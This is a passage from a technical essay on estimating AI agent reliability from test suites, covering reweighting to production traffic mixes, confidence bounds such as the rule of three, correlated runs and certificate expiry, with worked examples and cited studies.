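Older studies of conventional software disagree about how much errors in the operational profile affect reliability estimates. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random graphs to represent programs and introduced errors into the profile. The error in the estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile for all four reliability models they tried. In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) used a software system whose faults they knew in advance. They found that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the models' predictions, though the size of the effect depended on how accurately the engineers had tested the system.

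The error in the weighted sum grows linearly with the error in the traffic shares. If an engineer overstates one share by ten points and understates another by ten, the overall rate is wrong by a tenth of the difference between the two success rates. The models in both studies predict reliability while engineers are still testing the software and removing faults, so a wrong profile probably affects which faults the engineers find as well as the weights. This could explain the nonlinear growth in error. When a company tests a finished agent and doesn't change it afterwards, a wrong profile affects only the weights.

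Using the wrong mix does not always make an estimate less accurate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated test results for a system with a known success rate of 58.6%. With small samples, a simple Bayesian estimate was off by 1.3 points when it used dataset sizes as shares and by 0.8 points when it used the true shares. With ten times as much data, the error was 0.5 points with dataset sizes and 0.7 points with the true shares. The wrong shares evidently gave almost the same average as the right ones. Errors in the shares matter only if they move weight between classes with different success rates, and even then they can cancel out.

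### When the mix is uncertain

Before launching its agent, a company may have only a rough idea of the traffic mix. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when exact frequencies would be hard to defend.

Suppose the shop thinks each of its production shares could be wrong by up to ten percentage points. To find agent A's lowest possible success rate, its engineers give every class its minimum share, then assign the remaining traffic starting with the class where A does worst, filling each class to its maximum before moving to the next. The resulting mix is 10% order status, 20% returns, 40% billing disputes and 30% several requests, and A succeeds on 63.8% of it. Starting with A's best class instead gives its highest possible rate, 81.4%. Agent B's range is 73.4% to 82.6%.

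Both agents would face the same customers, so the engineers should compare them on one mix at a time. Agent B leads on every mix in the range, by 1.2 to 9.6 points. The shop can therefore choose B with confidence, even though the two agents' ranges overlap and it knows A's success rate only to within about 18 points.

If a small log of real conversations exists, the imprecise Dirichlet model turns it into bounds on each share. The assessor imagines s extra conversations without saying which classes they belong to. If mₖ of the M conversations in the log are in class k, the estimated share of that class lies between

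mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s)

The lower bound is the share if none of the imaginary conversations are in class k, and the upper bound is the share if all of them are. Suppose the shop has logged 20 conversations, four of them with several requests, and sets s = 2. The share of that class lies between 4/22 and 6/22, or 18% and 27%. The upper bounds can't all hold at once, since the same two imaginary conversations can't be in every class. To bound the overall rate, the engineers put both imaginary conversations in the agent's worst class, then both in its best. If the other 16 logged conversations match the production shares in the table, agent A's rate lies between 69.6% and 74.9%.

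That range understates the shop's uncertainty because it covers doubt about the prior but leaves out chance variation in which 20 conversations arrived. Even if the engineers know agent A's success rate in each class exactly, sampling error in the mix adds an uncertainty of about ten points either way to its estimated overall rate. The class rates also have errors, and putting confidence bounds on failures requires separate calculations.

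### Unknown mix against thin test evidence

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of uncertainty in a working system. The system's agents read the European Chemicals Agency's web page for a substance and list the official hazard statements on it. Any difference from the official list counts as a failure. Three agents, each built on a different model, read the same page, and a program keeps the statements that a majority report.

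The researchers tested nine substances, two with a single hazard statement and seven with several, and ran each model ten times on each substance. No model failed on the single-statement substances. On the others, GPT-5-mini failed in none of its 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. Qwen's overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on the traffic mix. It would be about 34% if 80% of requests concerned substances with several statements, and about 9% if only 20% did.

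When Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests concern single-statement substances, their envelope for the failure rate of the three models voting together ran from 0.0357 to 0.0620, a width of 0.0264 before rounding. Letting that share range from 5% to 35% increased the width to 0.0382. The unknown mix therefore added 0.0118, less than half the width already caused by the limited test evidence.

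The system's failure-rate envelope was 0.0010 to 0.0336 on the easy, single-statement substances and 0.0443 to 0.0691 on the others. The lowest overall failure rate combines the lower ends with the largest share of easy substances, 0.35 × 0.0010 + 0.65 × 0.0443 = 0.0291. The highest combines the upper ends with the smallest share, 0.05 × 0.0336 + 0.95 × 0.0691 = 0.0673. The two classes differ by only a few percentage points, so changing the mix has little effect on the overall rate. On these figures, uncertainty about the mix would widen the range as much as uncertainty from the test evidence only if the easy share could be anywhere from zero to about 65%.

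The envelope overstates the test evidence because it treats ten runs on one substance as ten independent requests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the envelope for the voting system widened to between 0.0484 and 0.4066, and the uncertainty about the mix became trivial by comparison. For this system, testing more substances would be a better use of money than studying the mix. Studying the mix could be the better choice for the shop's engineers if they had thousands of test results, because agent A's success rates differ by up to 58 points between classes.

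Tunctürk and colleagues chose the substances ad hoc and assumed the 20% share without a usage log, so they had no use for the Dirichlet bounds. Their classes would also be hard to apply to a real log, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer and can't be used to sort a request until someone has looked the answer up. They suggest sorting by something visible in the request instead, such as the size of the molecule. The shop has a similar problem if customers often start with a simple question and mention the billing dispute later.

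The choice of classes also determines whether test rates carry over to production. If the returns in the shop's suite are all within the time limit, but many real customers write in after it has passed, the 90% for returns is wrong in production even if the share of returns is exactly right. Splitting returns into early and late ones solves that problem but leaves fewer test cases in each class. Some variation is too fine to divide into classes. Zhao cites a study in which changing only the format of the prompt, not its meaning, moved the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. A shop won't keep a separate class for every message layout, so the test cases within each class need to vary as real messages do.

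## Reweighting test results to match production

If the shop's engineers discover after running their suite that it has the wrong mix, they can reweight the results without running it again.

### Weighting by class

The engineers take a random sample of production conversations, say 1,000, and sort them into the four classes they used for the tests. Suppose the sample has the same production shares as before. The weight of a class is its share of production divided by its share of the test, and each test result in the class counts that many times in the average. For agent A and a suite of 400 tests, the calculation is

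| Class of request | Tests | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 200 | 196 | 20/50 = 0.4 | 78.4 |
| Returns | 120 | 108 | 30/30 = 1 | 108 |
| Billing disputes | 60 | 36 | 30/15 = 2 | 72 |
| Several requests at once | 20 | 8 | 20/5 = 4 | 32 |
| Total | 400 | 348 | | 290.4 |

The unweighted score is 348/400 = 87.0%, and the reweighted score is 290.4/400 = 72.6%, agent A's success rate on the production mix.

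Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. Pollsters use it, for example, when their sample contains too few young people. It also lets testers with very different test suites reach the same result. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose pictures are 90% cats measures an accuracy of 94%, while one whose pictures are 90% dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs. If both testers weighted their results to that ratio, they would both get 90.7%.

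Mistakes in sorting the production sample distort the reweighted score. Customers with several requests often open with a question about an order. If the engineers file a quarter of those messages under order status, the reweighted score rises from 72.6% to 75.5%. Sample size matters less. Chance variation in the shares adds a standard error of 0.7 points with 1,000 conversations and about 2.2 points with 100.

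### Weighting individual cases

Engineers can also give each test case its own weight. Let x stand for what they know about a request before the agent handles it, such as its wording and the customer's order history. The weight is a density ratio,

w(x) = p_production(x) / p_test(x)

which measures how much more common such a request is in production than in the test. If yᵢ is 1 when the agent passes test i and 0 when it fails, the estimated production rate is

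(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)yᵢ

When x records only the class of a request, these weights are the class weights in the table. Statisticians call this method importance weighting. The usual machine learning reference is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which uses the same ratios to fit a model to the inputs it will receive in use. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes in use but the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

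Engineers can't directly calculate the probability of a customer's message, so they usually estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell test messages from production messages. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, a message to which the classifier assigns probability p of coming from production gets the weight p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. The weights become unstable as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99, which about doubles the influence of that test.

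### Missing cases and easy cases

Apart from random error, a reweighted score is reliable only if the test includes every class of case that occurs in production and the agent's success rate within each class is the same in production as in the test.

Suppose a tenth of customers ask about gift receipts and the suite has no such question. The weight for that class would be 10% divided by zero. If the engineers leave the class out and rescale the other shares, their estimate covers only nine-tenths of their customers, and the result does not show that the rest are missing.

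Public leaderboards have similar gaps. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) wanted to compare four web agents on four groups of tasks, but had to drop the visual tasks because the agent built on Llama 3.3 had no runs on them. With equal weight on the other three groups, the score of the leading agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from 33.9% to 30.0%, but the new score covers a narrower range of tasks.

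Test cases that are easier than real ones cause an error that is harder to notice. Suppose the shop's test disputes each concern a single invoice, while many real disputes concern two or three. If Agent A settles 60% of the test disputes but only 45% of the real ones, its production rate is 68.1%, but its reweighted score is still 72.6%. Reweighting also doubles the effect of the easy disputes by raising their share of the average from 15% to 30%.

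Reweighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of simple requests and 50% of complicated ones in a test suite with equal numbers of each, for a score of 70%. In production, 80% of requests are simple, so the reweighted score is 82%. But real requests are harder than the tests, and the agent succeeds on only 80% of the simple ones and 35% of the complicated ones, so its production success rate is 71%. The unweighted score was nearly right because the excess of complicated requests lowered it about as much as the easier tests raised it, and reweighting corrected only the first of these errors.

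Easy cases can also get into a suite by accident. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) generated new versions of benchmark questions to test models on different writing styles. A question's difficulty affected whether it yielded a usable version, so the new set could contain too many easy questions. To correct this, the paper measured each question's difficulty by the average score of all its tested models on the original, then weighted the new set to match the original mix of difficulty. The shop can't easily do the same, because it would have to run and grade agents on production requests to learn how difficult they are.

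Engineers can check a class by grading some real conversations from it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a similar audit for scores from a language model acting as judge. They adjust the judge's scores to match a small set of trusted grades, then collect a few more trusted grades in each new setting to check whether the adjusted scores are still right on average. The audit caught a model configuration they deliberately made unhelpful. But a small audit detects only large differences. With 60 test disputes and 50 real ones, the shop couldn't distinguish a gap smaller than about 18 points from chance, so it would probably miss the 15-point gap in the invoice example.

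### The cost in precision

In the shop's suite, 20 tests with several requests each represent a fifth of production traffic. If one of these tests had the opposite result, the unweighted score would change by a quarter of a point and the reweighted score by one point.

The effective sample size is a common measure of this cost:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of tests. In the shop's suite, the weights add up to 400 and their squares add up to 712, so the effective sample size is 400²/712, or about 225.

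A drop from 400 tests to 225 would raise the standard error by a third if results varied equally in every class. For agent A it doubles. When Wₖ is the share of class k in the average, sₖ the agent's success rate on it and nₖ the number of tests, the standard error is the square root of Σₖ Wₖ²sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ:

- unweighted: √(0.000025 + 0.000068 + 0.000090 + 0.000030) ≈ 0.015
- reweighted: √(0.000004 + 0.000068 + 0.000360 + 0.000480) ≈ 0.030

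Agent A almost always succeeds on order-status questions, so those results hardly vary. Reweighting gives these questions less weight and gives more to billing disputes and messages with several requests, where success is much less predictable. More than half of the variance now comes from 20 tests.

This can prevent the shop from choosing the better agent. Agent B leads agent A by 5.4 points on the production mix. But if the engineers test each agent on a separate set of 400 cases in the suite's proportions, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a lead of that size could easily be chance.

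Engineers who know the production mix before testing can avoid most of the cost by dividing the 400 tests differently:

| Division of 400 tests | Order status | Returns | Billing disputes | Several requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 3.0 points |
| Production shares | 80 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 1.9 points |
| Lowest possible error | 31 | 99 | 162 | 108 | 1.8 points |

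The last row follows Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which makes the number of tests in a class proportional to Wₖ√(sₖ(1 − sₖ)). The rule requires guessing the success rates before testing, and the best allocation differs between agents. Allocating tests by production share is a sensible default because it gives almost all of the benefit without the guess.

If the original 400 tests have already run, the engineers can add new ones in the categories where they lower the standard error most. Adding 40 billing disputes and 60 messages with several requests would lower it from 3.0 points to 2.0, while adding 100 tests in the old proportions would lower it only to 2.7.

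An easier option is to cap the largest weights. If the shop limits every weight to 2 and divides by the new total weight, agent A's standard error falls to 2.6 points, but its estimated success rate rises to 76.2%, which is 3.6 points too high. Capping is more useful when a few extreme weights come from an unreliable classifier. Here the weight of 4 is correct, so the cap mostly adds bias.

Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. Cases missing from the test have no weight, so the effective sample size can be high even when the tests leave out much of production traffic. Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem when reweighting a model's responses rather than users' requests. They used logged responses from one model configuration to estimate how well others would do on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous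 models. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. For configurations that differed substantially from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a kind that the new configuration would typically write. When they instead generated new responses and scored them with the adjusted judge, they ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

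Engineers can also reduce the number of tests without changing what the score estimates. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. By choosing questions adaptively, they reproduced the agent's benchmark score with an average error of about one percentage point, using 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run. They eventually deployed fixed subsets balanced by difficulty, which were simpler to operate. They measured accuracy against the full benchmark, so any mismatch between that benchmark and live traffic remains in the smaller one.

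### Reweighting public evaluations

Researchers have mostly tried reweighting on public data, with target mixes they chose themselves. Ren and Ahn weighted sessions from a real production log, but only to undo their own oversampling of difficult sessions.

Huang reweighted SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories, so that each repository counted equally. The largest change in score among 134 submissions was 12 points. Of the 45 pairs among the ten submissions with the highest original scores, only 5 had a clear winner that didn't depend on the weights, and 39 were too close to call. On τ²-bench, weighting the airline, retail and telephone tasks equally changed four agents' scores by at most 2.2 points, and none of the six pairs had a clear winner.

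Equal weighting is no closer to any particular company's traffic than the original mix, so these results show how sensitive the scores are to the weights, not what they would be in production. For engineers who don't know their mix, Huang also calculates the smallest change in weights that would erase one agent's lead over another. In the shop's original test, agent A leads agent B by 1.8 points. Agent A scores 8 points higher on order status and 20 points lower on messages with several requests, so moving 1.8/28, or 6.4%, of the total weight from order status to those messages would erase its lead.

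Weights can also correct for who took part in a test. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models, and weighted the results to match census data. Age made the most difference. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, so an unweighted panel of mostly young people would have overrated it. Census data is a good target for a general ranking, but a bank or a games company would need to weight by the ages of its own customers.

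### Combining weights with cheap grades

Reliable grades are often expensive, particularly when people have to read whole conversations. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine a few such grades with cheap signals for every test, such as scores from a language-model judge. Their deployment-weighted score is

estimate = Y_graded − β(S_graded − S_all)

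where Y is the average reliable grade, S the average judge score, and both averages use the production weights. Suppose the agent passes 74% of the graded tests, and the judge's average score is 80% on those tests but 77% on the whole suite. The graded tests were probably a little easier than the rest. With β = 0.5, the estimate falls by 1.5 points to 72.5%. A judge that is always ten points too generous does no harm, because the error raises both of its averages equally.

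Zhang and colleagues tested a related method that estimates a model's accuracy at each level of difficulty or question length. Across eight benchmarks and three models, its mean squared error was on average 5.5 times smaller than with the reliable grades alone. Part of the gain comes from measuring the error against the model's results on the same 500 questions. For a wider population of questions, their formula limits the gain to the total number of questions divided by the number with reliable grades, which is 2.5 when 200 of 500 have them. They did not test the deployment-weighted score experimentally. Its theory assumes that the density ratios are already known, and less reliable grades can't make up for missing or unusually easy cases.

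### Predicting results on a new benchmark

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, used density ratios to predict models' scores on a coding benchmark without running the benchmark's tests. They used two collections of programming tasks, BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and Evo (992 tasks), and trained a neural network to learn the distribution of task descriptions in each. They then used the ratio of the two distributions to reweight each model's results on one collection and predict its average score on the other.

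For four versions of CodeLlama, the predicted CodeBLEU scores were off by an average of 1.1 points out of 100. CodeBLEU measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution. The researchers also checked predictions of the share of programs that pass their tests, but only for the smallest model, and found errors of about 2 points in both directions.

The reweighting may have contributed little to this accuracy. Linear regression, one of the comparison methods, had an average error of 1.7 points, and its errors were equal and opposite in the two directions. For one model, it was 3.4 points off one way when predicting Evo from BigCodeBench and 3.4 points off the other way when predicting BigCodeBench from Evo. This would happen if the regression simply repeated the average score from the collection it was predicting from. If so, the two collections differed by only 1.7 points on average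 before reweighting, which removed about a third of the difference. With random samples of 100 tasks from each collection, the errors reached 17 points. Both collections contain similar coding problems, so predicting one from the other is an easier test than predicting production results from a benchmark.

### Doubly robust estimates

Engineers can also train a model to predict test results from the requests, and then average its predictions over production requests. A doubly robust estimate combines such predictions with reweighting:

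estimate = average prediction in production + weighted average of (actual − predicted) in the test

Suppose the predictions average 75% for the shop's production requests. On the test cases, weighted to the production mix, they are 2.4 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 72.6%. This estimate is accurate if either the predictions or the weights are good enough, because the correction is close to zero when the predictions are right, even with bad weights, and it removes the predictions' bias when the weights are right.

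Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied this to human ratings of chatbot responses, where the raters and conversations in a test can both differ from those in use. Their predictions drew on ratings from a language model instructed to rate responses as a person of a given age or ethnicity would. They used two sets of real conversations and created the differences between test and target themselves. With the PRISM data, for example, the test conversations were on controversial topics and the target conversations were on topics users chose themselves. They also varied how many ratings were missing. The table shows the average error of each method and how often its 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating.

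| Method | PRISM error (scale 1–100) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (scale 1–4) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Reweighting alone did worse than no correction. Guerdan and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the difficulty of estimating weights for text, where some weights become very large. Their formula also doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, so if the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, the estimated rating is about 30% too low. This may explain some of the very large error on PRISM. The shop's class weights average exactly 1, so they avoid this problem.

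The doubly robust results are encouraging, but the test conditions were partly artificial. GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings for PRISM, and the simulated ratings used for the table were reference ratings with controlled errors added. The method also assumes that the same kind of person would, on average, rate the same kind of response equally in the test and in production.

### A shift that occurred naturally

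Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, tested density-ratio corrections on a natural shift. They split Chatbot Arena conversations by date, and the models that visitors compared changed over time. They wanted to know how well a score learned from language-model judges would predict people's preferences in the latest conversations. They had human preferences for 2,816 early conversations and judges' labels for 3,590 from the middle period. They hid the human preferences for the 1,499 latest conversations until they had finished the analysis.

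They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The corrected estimate was 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. When checked against the hidden preferences, two versions of the score had values of 0.810 and 0.812, just below that interval. A simpler estimate without the density-ratio corrections, about 0.797, was closer to those values. The comparison isn't exact, because the estimates describe an idealized score, while the two versions checked were fitted to limited data. Still, it doesn't show that the corrections helped.

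The corrections did help in a second experiment, where the researchers created the shift by sampling US income records unevenly by age. They raised the estimate from 0.707 to 0.866, compared with 0.855 on the hidden data. Chatbot Arena is closer to production traffic because real people wrote the requests. But its visitors were choosing between answers, and the study didn't measure whether an agent completed their tasks.

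## What a test suite can certify, and for how long

A reweighted score estimates how often an agent succeeds in production. Before a launch, a company often also needs to know how high the failure rate could be without the tests having revealed it. In Zhao's example, a company runs a service that answers billing questions from an account summary and policy documents. It accepts a given version only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%.

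The claim covers only customers who bring billing disputes to this service, with each kind of dispute as common as it is in production. The unit is one conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an answer, is handed over to a person, or leaves, or when the conversation reaches a fixed length limit. Testers have to decide in advance how to score each ending. For example, if every handover counted as a success, a service that handed over every dispute would get a perfect score.

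Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information, and a false report that the dispute is settled. Clumsy wording doesn't count. Zhao's service can't change accounts. If it could, testers would have to check the outcome as well as the transcript.

An upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a chosen level of confidence. At 95%, the method sets the bound below the true rate in at most one test campaign in 20. In Zhao's illustration, the company's limit is 2.5%, a threshold chosen only as an example. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the company rejects the version because the upper bound is 2.9%. About 13 serious failures in 710 conversations would give those figures. The rejection doesn't prove that the true rate is above 2.5%.

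### 119 conversations without a failure

The smallest test that can support the claim has no failures. Suppose the service fails in a share p of conversations, and the testers draw n conversations independently and at random from the population. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2.5% and n = 119, that chance is 4.9%, so if all 119 conversations succeed, the company can reject a failure rate of 2.5% or more with 95% confidence. With 118 conversations the chance is 5.04%, just above the 5% limit.

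For any number of failure-free tests, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The equation then reduces to np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure to bound the rate at 1%, and about 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%.

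Allowing failures makes the test longer. A company that allows one serious failure needs 188 conversations to support the 2.5% claim, and one that allows two needs 250. The company has to decide how many failures to allow before testing. If engineers tried ten versions that each failed exactly 2.5% of the time, using 119 fresh conversations for each, there would be a 40% chance that at least one version passed.

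Good agents often fail the test too. An agent with a true failure rate of 1%, well under the limit, has only a 30% chance of completing 119 conversations without a failure. The longer test that allows two failures raises its chance of passing to 54%. If the graders notice only four out of five serious failures, the company needs 149 clean conversations instead of 119.

### Rare kinds of request

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 conversations at random from all its traffic and the agent handles every one correctly. The upper bound on its overall failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.3%. But if 1% of conversations are requests to close a dead relative's account, the sample will contain about ten of them. Ten successes give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, on the failure rate for those requests.

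The low overall bound doesn't rule out a high failure rate among these customers. If the agent mishandled 30% of their conversations, those failures would add only 0.3 points to the overall failure rate.

To bound the failure rate for this class at 2.5%, the shop needs 119 tests from the class with no failures. Collecting that many by random sampling would take about 11,900 conversations. Searching the log for them takes much less work, and if the shop also wants an overall rate, it can weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

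### Traffic that no test covers

Suppose that 10% of production traffic has no matching tests and that the agent succeeds on 90% of the rest. Its overall success rate is then between 81% (0.9 × 90%), if it fails on every untested request, and 91%, if it succeeds on all of them. More tests of the covered kinds would make the 90% more precise, but the range would still be ten points wide, because its width equals the share of traffic without matching tests. Only tests of the missing kinds, or an assumption about them, can narrow it. For example, assuming that the agent succeeds on at least half of the untested requests would raise the lower limit to 86%.

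Even a small share of uncovered traffic can make a strict failure limit impossible to certify. Under Zhao's 2.5% limit, a company that assumes nothing about untested requests can't certify the agent once those requests reach 2.5% of traffic. If untested requests make up 2%, the failure rate on the rest has to be below about 0.51%, which takes 586 clean tests to show instead of 119. If the company can reliably recognize unfamiliar requests, it could instead send them to its staff and certify the agent only for the others.

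The same gap arose in an earlier method for image classifiers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimated the failure rate in each, and weighted it by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. If a cell contained examples with different correct labels, they cautiously assumed that the classifier always failed there. If a cell had no examples, they took the classifier's own most common answer as correct, assuming that it did better than chance. A classifier that was consistently wrong in such a cell would therefore get a nearly perfect score for it. Applying this method to an agent would mean assuming that its usual answer to an untested kind of question is right.

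### A limit on how far the mix can move

If engineers don't know the production mix, they may still know roughly how far it could differ from the test mix. Suppose that no case is more than M times as frequent in production as in the test. If f(x) is the agent's chance of failing on case x, then

production failure rate = Σ p_production(x) f(x) ≤ Σ M p_test(x) f(x) = M × test failure rate

The two sides are equal only if every failure occurs on a case that is exactly M times as common in production as in the test suite. For the shop's suite, M is 4, because messages with several requests are four times as common in production. Agent A fails 13% of the tests, so its production failure rate can be at most 52%. This limit isn't very useful here, because the actual rate is 27.4%.

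The bound is more helpful when failures are rare. If 478 tests all pass, the test failure rate is below 0.625% at 95% confidence, so the production rate is below 2.5% on any mix within the limit, even if the engineers don't know which mix it will be.

The limit has to hold for individual cases as well as broad classes. Billing disputes are only twice as common in production as in the shop's suite, but if the suite has no disputes involving several invoices, no finite M covers the ones in production. When a share u of production traffic breaks the limit, the bound becomes M × test failure rate + u.

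### Repeated runs and related conversations

These calculations assume independent tests, and repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. If engineers run n tasks T times each, the results are worth about

nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent tests. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 1, the agent always passes or always fails a given task, and repeats add nothing. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. This is a separate loss from the one that uneven weights cause.

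Measured correlations between runs on the same question are well above zero. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models with web search 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. On the hardest level, which has 26 questions, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and a correlation of 0.63. Its 1,664 runs therefore gave about as much information as 41 independent runs, and the standard error was about 7.8 points. The paper also recommends a simpler formula that treats all runs as independent, but it would give a standard error of 1.2 points, which is far too small.

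In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), an experiment on what agents cost to run, each arm had 712 runs but gave only about as much information as 38 to 45 independent tasks, because costs were correlated across runs. This estimate applies to cost, not to success.

Mustahsan and colleagues calculate how much testing more tasks, instead of repeating the same ones, can reduce the standard error when results vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs. With 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks forty times each.

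Different test cases can also be related. The reading benchmark DROP asks several questions about each passage, and the mathematics benchmark MGSM has the same problems in many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) accounted for these relationships and found that the standard error tripled on DROP and nearly doubled on MGSM. A tripled standard error means that the result is only about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions.

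Ignoring the correlation between repeated runs can be a serious mistake in a certificate. Suppose the shop runs 12 billing disputes ten times each and sees no failures. Those 120 clean runs would support the 2.5% claim if they were independent. But if the agent handles each dispute either always correctly or always wrongly, the shop has only 12 tests, and the bound is 22%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be roughly 13%. The shop can't estimate the correlation from these runs, because every result is the same. It has to use a value from earlier tests or assume the worst case.

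Conversations sampled from production can also be related. Zhao points out that they may share a customer, an incident or a version of the retrieved documents. If a faulty invoice run sends hundreds of customers to the agent on one afternoon, a random sample from that afternoon could mostly repeat the same test. Sampling across several weeks, with one conversation per customer, reduces the problem.

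### Changes to the agent

Zhao's claim applies to one version of the service. A change to the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters or the routing of requests can invalidate the claim. A new group of users, a new grading rule or a new judge can also invalidate it. Zhao proposes that each certificate carry a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier review.

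Agents change often, even when the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent's harness (the software around the model). Each release ran twice on 50 software repairs, always with the same model. The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend.

Some of that variation is chance. The two runs of a task gave the same result 87.7% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release. The scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed. Some releases probably were better than others, but the range exaggerates the difference. The evidence that the agent's behaviour changed is clearer, because the share of tasks in which it produced a code change ranged from 52% to 94% across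 releases.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined the development of five coding agents, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. If a certificate expired with every release, it would last between about nine hours and five days. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full test campaigns, with a new campaign after a material change. Engineers could test a new release on the same 119 conversations, but only if they hadn't used those conversations to improve the agent. Otherwise, a clean result might show only that they had fixed those particular cases.

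### New users

A certificate can also lapse when the agent stays the same but its users change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustment for differences such as the kind and value of the work, 15% of novices' sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise.

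If novices succeeded 15% of the time and other users 30%, an increase in novices from 10% to 40% of users would lower the overall success rate from 28.5% to 24%, even if the agent didn't change. The real effect could be smaller, because novices may be less likely to run the tests that count as evidence of success, and a model that infers expertise from a transcript may rate users as more expert when the session goes well. When partial success also counts, the rates were 77% for novices and about 91% for other users.

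Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem when they deploy the cars in a new city. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) proposes updating the operational profile with data from all the cars in a fleet, then adding tests wherever the existing ones are too few for the new profile. It estimates the failure rate of a class as 1/(t + 2) after t tests without a failure, and weights these estimates by how common each class is.

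Suppose the shop wants this estimate to be at most 1%. On its original test mix, it could reach that with 130 clean tests of order status, 100 of returns, 71 of billing disputes and 40 of messages with several requests. On the production mix, the same results give 1.33%. The shop could get back to 1% with as few as 64 more clean tests, about 25 of billing disputes and 39 of messages with several requests, and it wouldn't have to repeat the other tests. But this estimate is an average over the failure rates that the engineers consider possible, so it is much less strict than a 95% bound. With one class and 119 clean tests, the estimate would be 0.8% and the bound would be 2.5%.

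*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) likewise recommends continuously monitoring the figures behind a reliability claim, so that engineers can update the argument while the system is in use.

### Users who bring harder tasks

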